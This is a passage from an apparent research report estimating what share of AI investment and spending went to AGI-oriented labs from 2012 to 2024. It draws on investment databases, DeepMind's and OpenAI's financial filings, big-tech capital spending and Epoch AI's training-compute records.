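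The missing prices probably explain the most. CSET thought the true total could be twice the total in the public data. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, an article by one of the CSET researchers, gives the estimates by country. Including estimates for undisclosed deals raises the total from $25.2 billion to $47.5 billion for the United States, and from $38.2 billion to $68.7 billion for the ten leading countries together. China's total rises by a smaller proportion, from $5.4 billion to $7.2 billion, so the correction also changes how the countries compare.

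CSET found, with moderate confidence, that most of the companies worked on transport, business services or general-purpose applications. In the United States and most other countries, medicine and the life sciences also attracted a lot of money. A larger share of Chinese investment went to transport, security and biometrics (such as facial recognition), and leisure. From 2015 to 2019, security and biometrics received 13% of the disclosed investment in Chinese AI companies, compared with 7% in the United States. Companies that focused on military and government work received 1% or less in both countries.

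CSET's category of general-purpose applications would presumably include both AGI-oriented labs and companies selling ordinary machine learning software to many industries, and CSET did not separate the two. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, the one large lab deal of 2019, equals about 2.5% of CSET's disclosed total and 1% of Stanford HAI's. It was one of the biggest investments in AGI up to then, but it was small compared with the money going into self-driving cars and business software.

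### The 2024 shares, step by step

The largest field in Quid's breakdown for 2024 is "AI infrastructure/research/governance", at $37.3 billion. Kariuki attributes its size to large investments in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he describes as "specifically building AI applications".

$37.3 billion ÷ $150.8 billion ≈ 25%

The other large fields were data management and processing ($16.6 billion), medicine and healthcare ($10.8 billion) and autonomous vehicles ($9.4 billion). Quid's 25 published fields total $123.8 billion, which leaves about $27 billion of private investment not assigned to any of them. The infrastructure category makes up 30% of the assigned money.

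The generative AI search gives a slightly lower answer:

$33.9 billion ÷ $150.8 billion ≈ 23%

Generative AI companies made up about a tenth of the AI companies that received their first funding in 2024 (214 of 2,049), but they raised a larger share of the money.

AI start-ups raised $101 billion in 2024, up from $55.6 billion in 2023, according to Crunchbase year-end figures reported by Tech Brew. Nearly a third went to foundation model companies. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that these companies raised $87 billion in 2025, up 180% from 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $31 billion ($87 billion ÷ 2.8).

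$31 billion ÷ $101 billion ≈ 31%

The 2024 total has since grown here too. Venture Capital Journal's *Funding for AI dominated in VC in 2025* puts AI funding at $203 billion in 2025, up 75% from the year before, which implies about $116 billion for 2024. That larger total lowers the foundation model share to 27%.

Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, reports more than $56 billion of private equity and venture capital investment in generative AI for 2024, almost double the $29 billion of 2023. Nearly $26 billion went to infrastructure and over $30 billion to applications, a category that includes foundation models. Hauerhof and Sandberg (2026), also of S&P Global, put the total for all AI at $109 billion. If the two publications use compatible definitions, generative AI took about half of that total, and foundation models took at most 28%.

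| Database and category | Amount | AI total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid, AI infrastructure/research/governance | $37.3 billion | $150.8 billion | 25% |
| Quid, generative AI | $33.9 billion | $150.8 billion | 23% |
| Crunchbase, foundation model companies | about $31 billion | $101 billion | 31% |
| S&P Global, all generative AI | over $56 billion | $109 billion | 51% |
| S&P Global, generative AI applications, including foundation models | over $30 billion | $109 billion | 28% |

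Apart from S&P Global's figure for all generative AI, the amounts are fairly close, between $30 billion and $37 billion. The totals they are divided by vary more. Crunchbase's share is higher because it counts less money in its category than Quid does, which makes its total smaller.

### Why the databases disagree

#### Mixed categories

S&P Global's generative AI figure includes Databricks, which sells tools for managing data, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Databricks alone raised $10 billion in December 2024. Without infrastructure companies, S&P Global's figure drops to a little over $30 billion, close to Quid's. Most of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from whether these suppliers are counted.

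Scale AI poses the same problem to a lesser degree. It raised $1 billion in 2024, and S&P Global classifies it as infrastructure. Classifying it as a foundation model company instead would raise the foundation model share by about one percentage point.

Stanford HAI's 2026 edition renames Quid's largest category "AI infrastructure/models/research/governance". Stanford HAI says the category's trend shows growing investment in the foundations of AI "rather than a precise measure of any single one of those areas". The category was not meant to measure investment in AGI-oriented labs, and the four large rounds by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would make up only about 60% of it.

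The same four rounds account for $22.6 billion of Crunchbase's roughly $31 billion. Three smaller developers of large models, Mistral, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence, raised about $2.1 billion in the rounds that Kariuki lists. Over $6 billion went to other companies or deals, and some of those recipients may have had no interest in AGI.

#### The timing of large rounds

The split between AGI-oriented labs and applied machine learning depends on a few large deals. Quid recorded 3,526 private investments in AI in 2024, of which only 15 were larger than $1 billion. CSET assigns each deal to the year the company announced it, and two of the largest were announced late in December 2024, Databricks's $10 billion on the 17th and xAI's $6 billion on the 23rd.

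A short delay to either would have changed Crunchbase's share for 2024, assuming that Crunchbase counted both in full:

- xAI's round slips into January: $25 billion ÷ $95 billion ≈ 26%
- Databricks' round slips into January: $31 billion ÷ $91 billion ≈ 34%

Differences of a few percentage points between years therefore mean little, and pooling the years gives a more reliable figure. Foundation model companies received about $53 billion out of $157 billion, or 34%, in Crunchbase's combined figures for 2023 and 2024.

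#### Stakes held by Microsoft and Amazon

Much of the labs' funding came from cloud companies, which get part of the money back when the labs rent computers from them. Our World in Data notes that CSET counts these investments like any others. S&P Global describes its total as private equity and venture capital. That label is less accurate for Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024.

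A cloud company that buys a stake in a lab also gains a large customer, so it may accept a deal that a pension fund would refuse. That is a reason to leave these stakes out of a study of what investors believe, but a measure of what the labs received should include them, because the labs can spend the money whoever provides it. Without Amazon's $4 billion, Crunchbase's 2024 share falls from 31% to 28%.

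The choice matters more for 2023. Foundation model companies took 40% of Crunchbase's AI total that year, or about $22 billion. If $10 billion of this was Microsoft's money for OpenAI, leaving it out would lower the share to about 27% ($12 billion of $46 billion). The share would then rise to nearly a third in 2024 instead of falling from 40%.

Investors' preferences probably changed too, though the size of the drop from 40% depends a lot on how one counts a few very large investments. S&P Global found that the ten largest generative AI rounds of 2023 all went to companies building their own foundation models, but that interest in such companies began to slip late in the year. In the first quarter of 2024, generative AI companies without their own foundation models raised more than twice as much as a year earlier. Teare likewise told Tech Brew that a growing share of the money was going to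 infrastructure and applied AI.

### How fast the answer moves

By 2025 the drop had reversed. In Quid's data, the category for infrastructure, models, research and governance received $143.2 billion of $344.7 billion, or 42%, up from 25% a year earlier. In Crunchbase's data, foundation model companies received 40%, about the same as in 2023. The 2024 figures alone suggested that money was spreading into applied AI, but the 2025 figures suggested the opposite.

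The increase came from a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $58.5 billion in 2025, two-thirds of all the money that went to foundation model companies, according to TechBriefly. Much of that was OpenAI's $40 billion round. If that round is excluded from both the category and the total in Quid's figures, the category's share falls from 42% to 34%. Hauerhof and Sandberg find the same concentration in S&P Global's data, where rounds of at least $1 billion made up 82% of the growth in AI investment.

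Some of the change in Quid's figures may also come from reclassification. The 2026 edition renames the top category and uses a different list of fields, with new entries for AI agents, cloud computing and defence. The 2024 figure for generative AI may have changed too. Stanford HAI describes the 2025 total of $170.9 billion as an increase of "over 200%", but the increase from the previous edition's 2024 figure of $33.9 billion would be about 400%. If the true increase was between 200% and 300%, the revised 2024 figure is between $43 billion and $57 billion. Generative AI's share of private investment in 2024 would then be 28% to 38%, compared with 23% using the original figures.

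### A rough total for the labs, 2012 to 2024

Shares for single years jump about. A sum of the largest known deals gives a steadier, if cruder, figure for the whole period:

- Microsoft's investment in OpenAI: $13.75 billion
- OpenAI's round of October 2024: $6.6 billion
- Amazon's investment in Anthropic: $8 billion
- Google's investment in Anthropic: $2.55 billion
- xAI's funding to the end of 2024: $12 billion

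These add up to $42.9 billion. For comparison, the 15 countries with the most private AI investment attracted about $725 billion between 2013 and 2024, based on Kariuki's country totals.

$42.9 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ 6%

Including the $650 million that Google paid for DeepMind, the total is just under 3% of the $1.6 trillion of corporate investment over the same years.

The sum is imprecise. It leaves out smaller investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, and early donations to OpenAI. It may also count some money twice, because Microsoft could have contributed to the October 2024 round, and companies do not always pay an investment in full when they announce it. Even if the labs raised twice this sum, their share would be about 12% of private investment and 5% of corporate investment.

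More than half of the $42.9 billion dates from 2024. For most of the period, outside investors put far less into AGI-oriented labs than into cars, medicine and business software. The largest omission from the total is Google's funding of DeepMind after 2014, which was not raised through investment rounds.

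## What company accounts and capital spending show

Company accounts fill part of the largest gap in the investment databases, Google's funding of DeepMind after 2014. DeepMind's British company recorded costs of about £6.6 billion over eight of the nine years from 2016 to 2024. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $8.6 billion, a fifth of the $42.9 billion in known deals for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The true cost is probably higher, because the accounts seem to leave out much of the computing the company's researchers use.

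In 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI together spent about 1% as much as large technology companies spent on their own AI work. The labs were spending far more by 2024, but so were the companies that build data centres, and those companies don't tell investors how much of the money is for AGI.

### DeepMind's accounts

British law requires private companies above a modest size to publish accounts, even if a foreign group owns them. The table gives DeepMind's costs for the years with confirmed figures.

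| Year | Staff and related costs, £ million | All costs, £ million | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104.7 | at least 145.8 | up to 72% |
| 2017 | about 200 | about 357 | 56% |
| 2018 | 398 | about 573 | 69% |
| 2019 | 468 | about 742 | 63% |
| 2021 | 969.4 | 1,254 | 77% |
| 2022 | 594.5 | 1,010 | 59% |
| 2023 | 826.2 | 1,390.6 | 59% |
| 2024 | 1,011.9 | 1,114.3 | 91% |

The 2016 figures are from Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. The total is staff costs plus a £41.1 million management fee, which covered property and running computer systems.

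The totals for 2017 to 2019 are estimates, calculated as each year's loss plus its revenue. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) gives a loss of £470.2 million and revenue of £102.8 million for 2018, so DeepMind's costs were about £573 million. This method includes interest and tax, so the estimates are less exact than the published totals for later years. The 2019 staff figure comes from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020).

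From 2021, the table uses DeepMind's own figures for administration expenses. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), and those for the last two years come from its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

#### Staff

According to Quartz, "staff and related costs" covers payroll, travel, office hardware and software, and presumably pay in shares. Other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's workforce and charge DeepMind for it, so the figure also depends on how Alphabet divides its wage bill. The auditors identified these charges as an area where managers could misstate the accounts, and tested the calculations.

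DeepMind's staff costs fell by 39% in 2022, but a single year's staff bill is a poor guide to how much research the company did. The directors attribute the fall in expenses that year to lower staff costs, "including stock based compensation", and the cost of share awards can change without anyone leaving or doing less work.

#### Computing

DeepMind's accounts have no separate line for computing. British reporting rules let a wholly owned company omit details of its dealings with other companies in its group, and DeepMind uses this exemption.

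Excluding staff costs, DeepMind's expenses fell from £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. The directors attribute the fall in total expenses to "a reduction in recharges from group undertakings". Google was still developing its Gemini models in 2024, so DeepMind is unlikely to have used four-fifths less computing that year. More likely, other parts of Alphabet bore costs that they had previously charged to DeepMind.

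Two other figures suggest that the machines DeepMind uses are on another company's books. DeepMind's own IT equipment had originally cost £709,000 and had no remaining book value by the end of 2024. The company also reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating during the year:

7,400,000 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 845 kilowatts

That averages less than 1 megawatt, about enough for some large offices. OpenAI was using about 600 megawatts of data-centre power by the end of the same year.

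#### What the company covers

DeepMind's accounts also probably exclude the cost of most of the former Google Brain researchers who joined the lab in the 2023 merger. The *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) describes the merger as an "internal alignment of priorities" that had no impact on the company's operations, and the British company had no branches abroad. The total for Google DeepMind as a whole would therefore be larger.

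#### Revenue, profit and loans

DeepMind's revenue comes from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research. In 2024 they paid £1,325 million, more than DeepMind's administration expenses of £1,114 million, because the fee includes a profit margin. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports that DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020. The size of the profit depends on the price that one part of Alphabet agrees to pay another, so it isn't evidence of outside customers. Adding Alphabet's payments to DeepMind's costs would count the same research twice.

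Google had earlier covered DeepMind's losses with loans. Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* reports that Google waived repayment of £1.1 billion in 2019. This is good evidence of how much Google was willing to spend on the lab without being repaid. Adding the loan to DeepMind's annual costs would count the same money twice, since DeepMind had borrowed it to pay those costs.

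Newspapers also distort the trend when they convert the figures to dollars. DeepMind's loss was £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, a rise of a little over 1%. Bloomberg converted the first to $572 million and The Standard converted the second to $649 million, which together make the loss appear to rise by 13%. Nearly all the apparent increase comes from the exchange rate, so comparisons between years are safer in pounds.

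### OpenAI's early tax filings

OpenAI started as a US non-profit, so it had to file a public tax return, Form 990, each year. These returns are more useful than DeepMind's accounts because some of them list cloud computing separately. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* gives the totals from 2016 onwards. Siviq, a website that republishes tax data, has a breakdown of the 2016 return, and its *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* has the figures for 2017 and 2018.

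| Year | Total expenses | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $7.1 million (63%) | $2.3 million (21%) |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $15.8 million (55%) | part of $12.9 million in other expenses |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $15.4 million (30%) | $30.6 million (59%) |

In 2016 OpenAI spent most of its money on staff. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, received $1.9 million, 17% of the organisation's spending. By 2018, pay and benefits had roughly doubled, while spending on cloud computing had grown 13-fold to become the largest expense.

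DeepMind's costs were about 17 times OpenAI's in 2016 and still more than ten times OpenAI's in 2018. Any estimate of early spending by AGI-oriented labs is therefore mainly an estimate of DeepMind's spending, and DeepMind's accounts are less informative than OpenAI's.

The filings also show that a pledge can far exceed actual spending. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but the non-profit recorded only about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020. Some of these were not cash, such as the $5 million in shares and $600,000 in intellectual property on the 2018 return. Counting the pledge as AI spending for 2015 would overstate what OpenAI spent over its first three years by a factor of about 11.

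The same contribution can appear in different years in different records. One donor promised $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI's audited accounts record the money in 2017, but its tax return records it in 2018. Both show the same expenses for 2018, so expenses are the better measure.

After 2018 the non-profit's filings are no longer a useful guide to OpenAI's spending, because OpenAI moved its research into a new company, OpenAI LP, which did not have to publish the same information. The non-profit's expenses fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million in 2019, the year Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 describes GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessor, as an achievement made through the non-profit's control of OpenAI LP. The non-profit had 11 employees that year, and grants made up $10.3 million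 of its $13.0 million in expenses.

### OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022

No public accounts cover OpenAI's spending for 2019 to 2021, and later figures depend on leaks, press reports and estimates. Fortune reported in January 2023 that OpenAI expected to have spent $416 million on computing and data in 2022, and $89 million on staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and the rest on serving users. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2024 was $2.5 billion.

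Put beside the tax returns, the 2022 figures continue the shift from people to machines. For each dollar of pay, OpenAI spent:

- 33 cents on cloud computing in 2016
- $1.98 on cloud computing in 2018
- $4.66 on computing and data in 2022

The last figure may be a little too high for a fair comparison, because it includes data and leaves out staff share options.

The same ratios give a rough idea of the computing costs missing from DeepMind's accounts. If Google spent $1.98 to $4.66 on computing for each dollar of DeepMind's 2024 staff costs, the computing cost £2.0 billion to £4.7 billion, or about $2.6 billion to $6 billion. This is only an illustration, because DeepMind's staff costs include more than pay, and Google designs many of its own chips, so it may pay less for computing than OpenAI did. But the result suggests that DeepMind's published costs for 2024 could be less than half of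 the true amount.

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $9.5 billion on compute in 2024. Some of this was inference for paying customers, including companies that used the models for ordinary tasks such as customer service. It is reasonable to count all of this as spending by AGI-oriented labs, but the total overstates how much went towards building AGI.

### The labs' share in 2016

To calculate the labs' share of AI spending, we need a total for AI spending inside companies. One of the few for the early years is in the McKinsey Global Institute's *Artificial Intelligence: The Next Digital Frontier?* (2017), which estimated that large technology companies such as Google and Baidu spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. About 90% of this went to R&D and to deploying AI in products and operations, and the other 10% went to acquisitions.

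The calculation has five steps:

1. DeepMind's costs: £104.7 million + £41.1 million = £145.8 million
2. In dollars, at the $1.31 to the pound that Quartz used: about $191 million
3. With OpenAI's $11 million: about $202 million
4. Technology companies' spending without acquisitions: 90% of $20 billion to $30 billion = $18 billion to $27 billion
5. Share: $202 million ÷ $27 billion ≈ 0.7%, or $202 million ÷ $18 billion ≈ 1.1%

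The exchange rate makes little difference. The pound fell sharply after the vote to leave the European Union and averaged about $1.35 in 2016. At that rate, the labs spent $208 million, and the share is 0.8% to 1.2%.

Excluding DeepMind's work for Google's products changes the estimate slightly more. DeepMind earned £40.2 million from other parts of Alphabet in 2016. If its applied work for them cost the same amount, the labs' AGI-related spending falls to about $150 million, and the share falls to between 0.6% and 0.8%.

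Computing costs missing from DeepMind's accounts could raise the share. If DeepMind cost three times as much as its accounts show, the two labs spent about $584 million, or 2% to 3% of the total. OpenAI's filing gives some reason to doubt that so much was missing in 2016, since its cloud bill that year was only a third of what it spent on pay. DeepMind may have spent relatively more on computing, because it had trained AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March.

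The total is the weakest part of the calculation. McKinsey's highest figure is 50% above its lowest, and "deployment" could include a lot of ordinary engineering. Counting only research would shrink the total and raise the labs' share. Adding Google Brain or Facebook's AI research lab to the labs, as the technical rule eventually does, would also raise their share. But AGI-oriented work would have had to cost $1.8 billion, almost nine times what DeepMind and OpenAI recorded, to reach even 10% of the lowest total.

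The US National Science Foundation asks companies how much of their R&D concerns AI. Because individual answers are confidential, it publishes results only for groups of companies, such as industries. Its figures therefore show how much R&D businesses classify as AI, but they can't separate OpenAI's spending from that of a bank building a fraud detector. The figures for R&D performed in the United States also exclude DeepMind's work in London.

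### Alphabet's shared AI costs

The "Alphabet-level activities" line in Alphabet's annual reports comes closer to the cost of the company's general AI work. It covers the part of operating profit not assigned to Google Services (search, advertising, YouTube and similar products), Google Cloud, or Other Bets, a group of newer businesses such as self-driving cars.

That last line includes the cost of some of the AI research that Alphabet's businesses share, such as the development of its general AI models. After the 2023 merger, Alphabet put Google DeepMind there. DeepMind had previously been in Other Bets, and Google Brain in Google Services.

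The line showed a loss of $1.3 billion in 2022, $9.2 billion in 2023 and $10.5 billion in 2024. It would be wrong to treat the jump in 2023 as a sevenfold increase in spending on general AI, for three reasons:

- Google DeepMind joined the line during 2023, so part of the increase is a change of label.
- The line also contains shared legal, finance and personnel costs, charitable work and some fines. In 2023 it included most of the roughly $3.9 billion that Alphabet spent on redundancies and on giving up office space.
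- Gains from currency hedging, a form of insurance against changes in exchange rates, go into the same line. They were about $2 billion in 2022, which made that year's loss look smaller.

The 2024 Alphabet-level loss is still useful as a rough ceiling. It equals 21% of Alphabet's $49.3 billion in R&D that year, while DeepMind's British company cost about $1.4 billion, or 3%. If Alphabet recorded most of its shared model development in that loss, the true cost was probably between the two. The illustrative estimate for computing would put the British company's full cost at $4 billion to $7.4 billion, which is within that range.

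The line isn't a strict ceiling, because Alphabet includes only "certain" shared AI research in it. Work that adapts a Gemini model for search may stay in Google Services, and renting the model to customers belongs to Google Cloud. The division follows how Alphabet manages its businesses, so a model developed as a step towards AGI would appear in the same place as one developed to improve every Google product, and at Google they are often the same model.

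### Capital spending

Capital expenditure is much larger than any of the labs' budgets. The table shows what the four largest US spenders reported, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's financial year ends in June. Only Meta's figures include payments on finance leases, which are long-term rentals that work much like purchases.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 |
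| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| Microsoft | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Total | 151.0 | 141.2 | 219.2 |

The four companies' total capital spending fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, mainly because Amazon spent less on warehouses and transport after expanding them quickly during the pandemic. Their total rose 55% in 2024, and the companies cited AI as a major reason.

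Amazon told investors that most of its 2024 capital spending was on technology infrastructure, mainly for its cloud business and partly to meet demand for AI services. It also spent money on warehouses and delivery. Alphabet said its capital spending went mainly on servers, followed by data centres, to support Google Services, Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, but it did not say how much each received.

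In July 2024 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that cloud and AI accounted for nearly all of the previous quarter's capital spending, which was $19 billion including finance leases. About half of the cloud and AI spending was for building and leasing data centres that Microsoft expected to earn money from over 15 years or more. Most of the rest went to servers, including both ordinary processors and the graphics chips used for AI.

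Meta drew the most useful distinction, between generative AI and its "core business", meaning mainly its social networks and the advertising on them. In January 2025 it told investors that its spending would grow to support both, and that most of its 2025 capex would "continue to be directed" to the core business. The word "continue" implies that this was already true in 2024. If so, generative AI received less than half of that year's $39.2 billion, or under $19.6 billion.

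Under the stated-aim rule, all $39.2 billion of Meta's capital spending could count as AGI-oriented because of Mark Zuckerberg's January 2024 announcement about general intelligence. But Meta said more than half of it was for feeds, advertising and other established products.

### From capital spending to AGI spending

Capital spending covers more than AI, including warehouses, offices, land, network cables and servers that store email or run online shops. A building may also outlast several generations of chips. Microsoft can build a data centre because it expects demand for AI, then use part of it for a customer's payroll system.

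Much of the remaining AI spending goes to applied machine learning, such as Meta's recommender systems. Amazon also builds capacity for customers such as banks that rent its AI servers. Even spending on generative AI is only a rough measure of spending on AGI, because it includes tools that write advertisements or summarise meetings.

Capex can also understate the labs' spending. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rented their computing in this period, so the servers appear in their suppliers' capex. No company's capex includes the labs' salaries or the electricity that runs the machines.

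A comparison of the labs' computing bills with the four companies' capex shows how much the timing matters:

$9.5 billion ÷ $219.2 billion ≈ 4%

The result compares one year's rent with the purchase price of equipment that will last several years. As a made-up example, suppose a cloud company charges $35 a year to rent out equipment that cost it $100. OpenAI and Anthropic would then need about $27 billion of equipment, or 12% of the four companies' 2024 capex. Some of that equipment would have been bought in earlier years, so its share of 2024 purchases would be below 12%. But the calculation also leaves out the machines a cloud company must buy before a lab starts paying for them, when it expects the lab to grow.

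Neither percentage includes Google DeepMind or Meta's large-model teams. Google and Meta own the chips these teams use, and their capital spending figures don't show which teams use them. Separating these teams' computing from the rest requires estimates of the chips themselves.

### One dollar in three records

Circular deals between cloud companies and labs make double counting worse when the cloud company spends the money it gets back on new data centres. In a simplified case, a dollar Microsoft invests in OpenAI returns as a cloud fee, and Microsoft puts the whole fee into a new data centre, with nothing left for electricity, wages or profit.

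| Step | What happens | Record | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft buys a stake in OpenAI | Investment database, as money raised by an AI company | $1 |
| 2 | OpenAI rents Microsoft's machines to train a model | OpenAI's accounts, as a research cost | $1 |
| 3 | Microsoft spends the fee on a data centre | Microsoft's accounts, as capex | $1 |
| | Total if someone adds the three records | | $3 |

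Every entry is correct, but only one dollar has moved, and at the end it has left Microsoft to pay for construction.

OpenAI trained its model on machines that Microsoft already had. The new data centre will open later, and Microsoft may rent it to OpenAI or to a hospital. The first two entries therefore clearly belong to an AGI-oriented lab, but the third may pay for applied machine learning.

If all of Microsoft's $13.75 billion went round this circle once, the three records would add up to $41.25 billion, three times the original sum. In practice the total would be smaller because OpenAI also pays salaries and Microsoft has other costs, but it could grow if Microsoft reinvested its cloud income in OpenAI.

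Choosing one record to suit the question avoids this. Investment databases show who financed the labs, the labs' own costs show what they used, and capital spending shows how much the cloud companies built. Calculating a share also requires a total of the same kind, so OpenAI's research costs should be divided by other companies' AI research costs, as in the calculation for 2016. Dividing them by venture capital or capital spending also gives a percentage, but the denominator may not include the money in the numerator.

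## Who trained the largest models

DeepMind, OpenAI and Google DeepMind carried out six of the 18 record-setting training runs between AlexNet and the end of 2024. Other parts of Google carried out seven, and a university and four other companies carried out the rest. These counts come from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

But the database is a poor guide to spending. It covers only final training runs, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and it has almost no figures for recommender systems.

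### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Some developers publish how much computation a training run used. For the others, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first counts operations. For most language models the total is roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the network's adjustable weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

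6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The number 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

The second method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is usually 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data. OpenAI's Image GPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation:

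2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

For many recent models, developers publish too little for either method, so Epoch AI infers the computation from the model's test scores. An estimate it grades "confident" should be right to within a factor of 3, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of about 31. *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's table of the largest runs, grades the two largest of the period, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, as speculative.

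To turn operations into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide them by the number a chip performs in an hour and multiply by the hourly rent. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B works out as follows:

1. Operations per chip-hour: 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸
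2. Chip-hours: 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 26.7 million
3. Cost: 26.7 million × $2 ≈ $53 million

At 30% utilisation and $3 an hour, the same run costs about $107 million. The cost is therefore uncertain even when the amount of computation is well known.

### The record-setting runs

The table shows the training runs that set records in Epoch AI's data, with AlexNet for comparison. AlexNet did not set a record, since Google had used about three times as much computation on a language model in 2007. The table leaves out Google's Minerva and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo because each beat the previous record by less than 10%, well within the margin of error.

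| Published | Model | Developer | Operations | Core AGI-oriented lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | No |
| January 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | Google | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | No |
| June 2014 | SPPNet | Microsoft and Chinese universities | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | No |
| September 2014 | VGG16 | University of Oxford | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| September 2014 | Seq2Seq LSTM | Google | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | No |
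| December 2014 | SNM-skip | Google | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | No |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | DeepMind | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| January 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| September 2016 | GNMT | Google | 6.6 × 10²¹ | No |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Facebook | 8.7 × 10²¹ | No |
| September 2019 | Megatron-BERT | Nvidia | 2.2 × 10²² | No |
| October 2019 | T5-11B | Google | 3.3 × 10²² | No |
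| October 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ | Yes |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | Yes |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 3.7 × 10²³ | No |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Google | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

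GNMT, the neural network that Google built for Google Translate, is the clearest example of a record training run for a product. It took more than three times as much computation as AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and remained the largest training run for 19 months. DeepMind set its records with programs that played Go and with AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II.

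Most of the other runs outside the core labs were research projects, not product work. T5, FLAN and PaLM are general-purpose language models, like GPT-3. Every record from GPT-3 onwards counts as AGI-oriented under the technical rule, which classifies runs by the kind of model, but only half do under the stated-aim rule. PaLM and Gemini Ultra are classified differently under the stated-aim rule, partly because Google Brain and DeepMind merged in the time between them.

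A count of records gives a run that led for three weeks, such as Jurassic-1, the same weight as one that led for a year. The core labs held the record for about 4.6 of the 9.25 years from AlphaGo Fan to the end of 2024, or 49% of the time.

### Whether a new class of runs began in 2015

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 milestone systems published since 1952. They found that the computation used in a typical training run had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also described a separate class of "large-scale" models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much computation as other models of their time. The computation used to train these models doubled more slowly, about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that large corporations had broken the earlier trend because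 they had bigger training budgets.

The boundary between the two classes was partly a matter of judgement. The researchers first decided by looking at a chart which models belonged to the new class, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. They wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction".

Two later DeepMind systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, strongly affected the trend. When Sevilla and colleagues removed both from the record-setting models after 2015, the doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5, and the trend line explained 93% of the variation between models, up from 66%. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI excluded the pair because they "single-handedly warp the trend". This raised the estimated growth of computation in the largest models since 2018 from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

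The figures for these two systems have since changed greatly. According to an earlier analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, roughly 300 times less. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not explain the change. The new figure may leave out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to produce training data, which took most of the computation.

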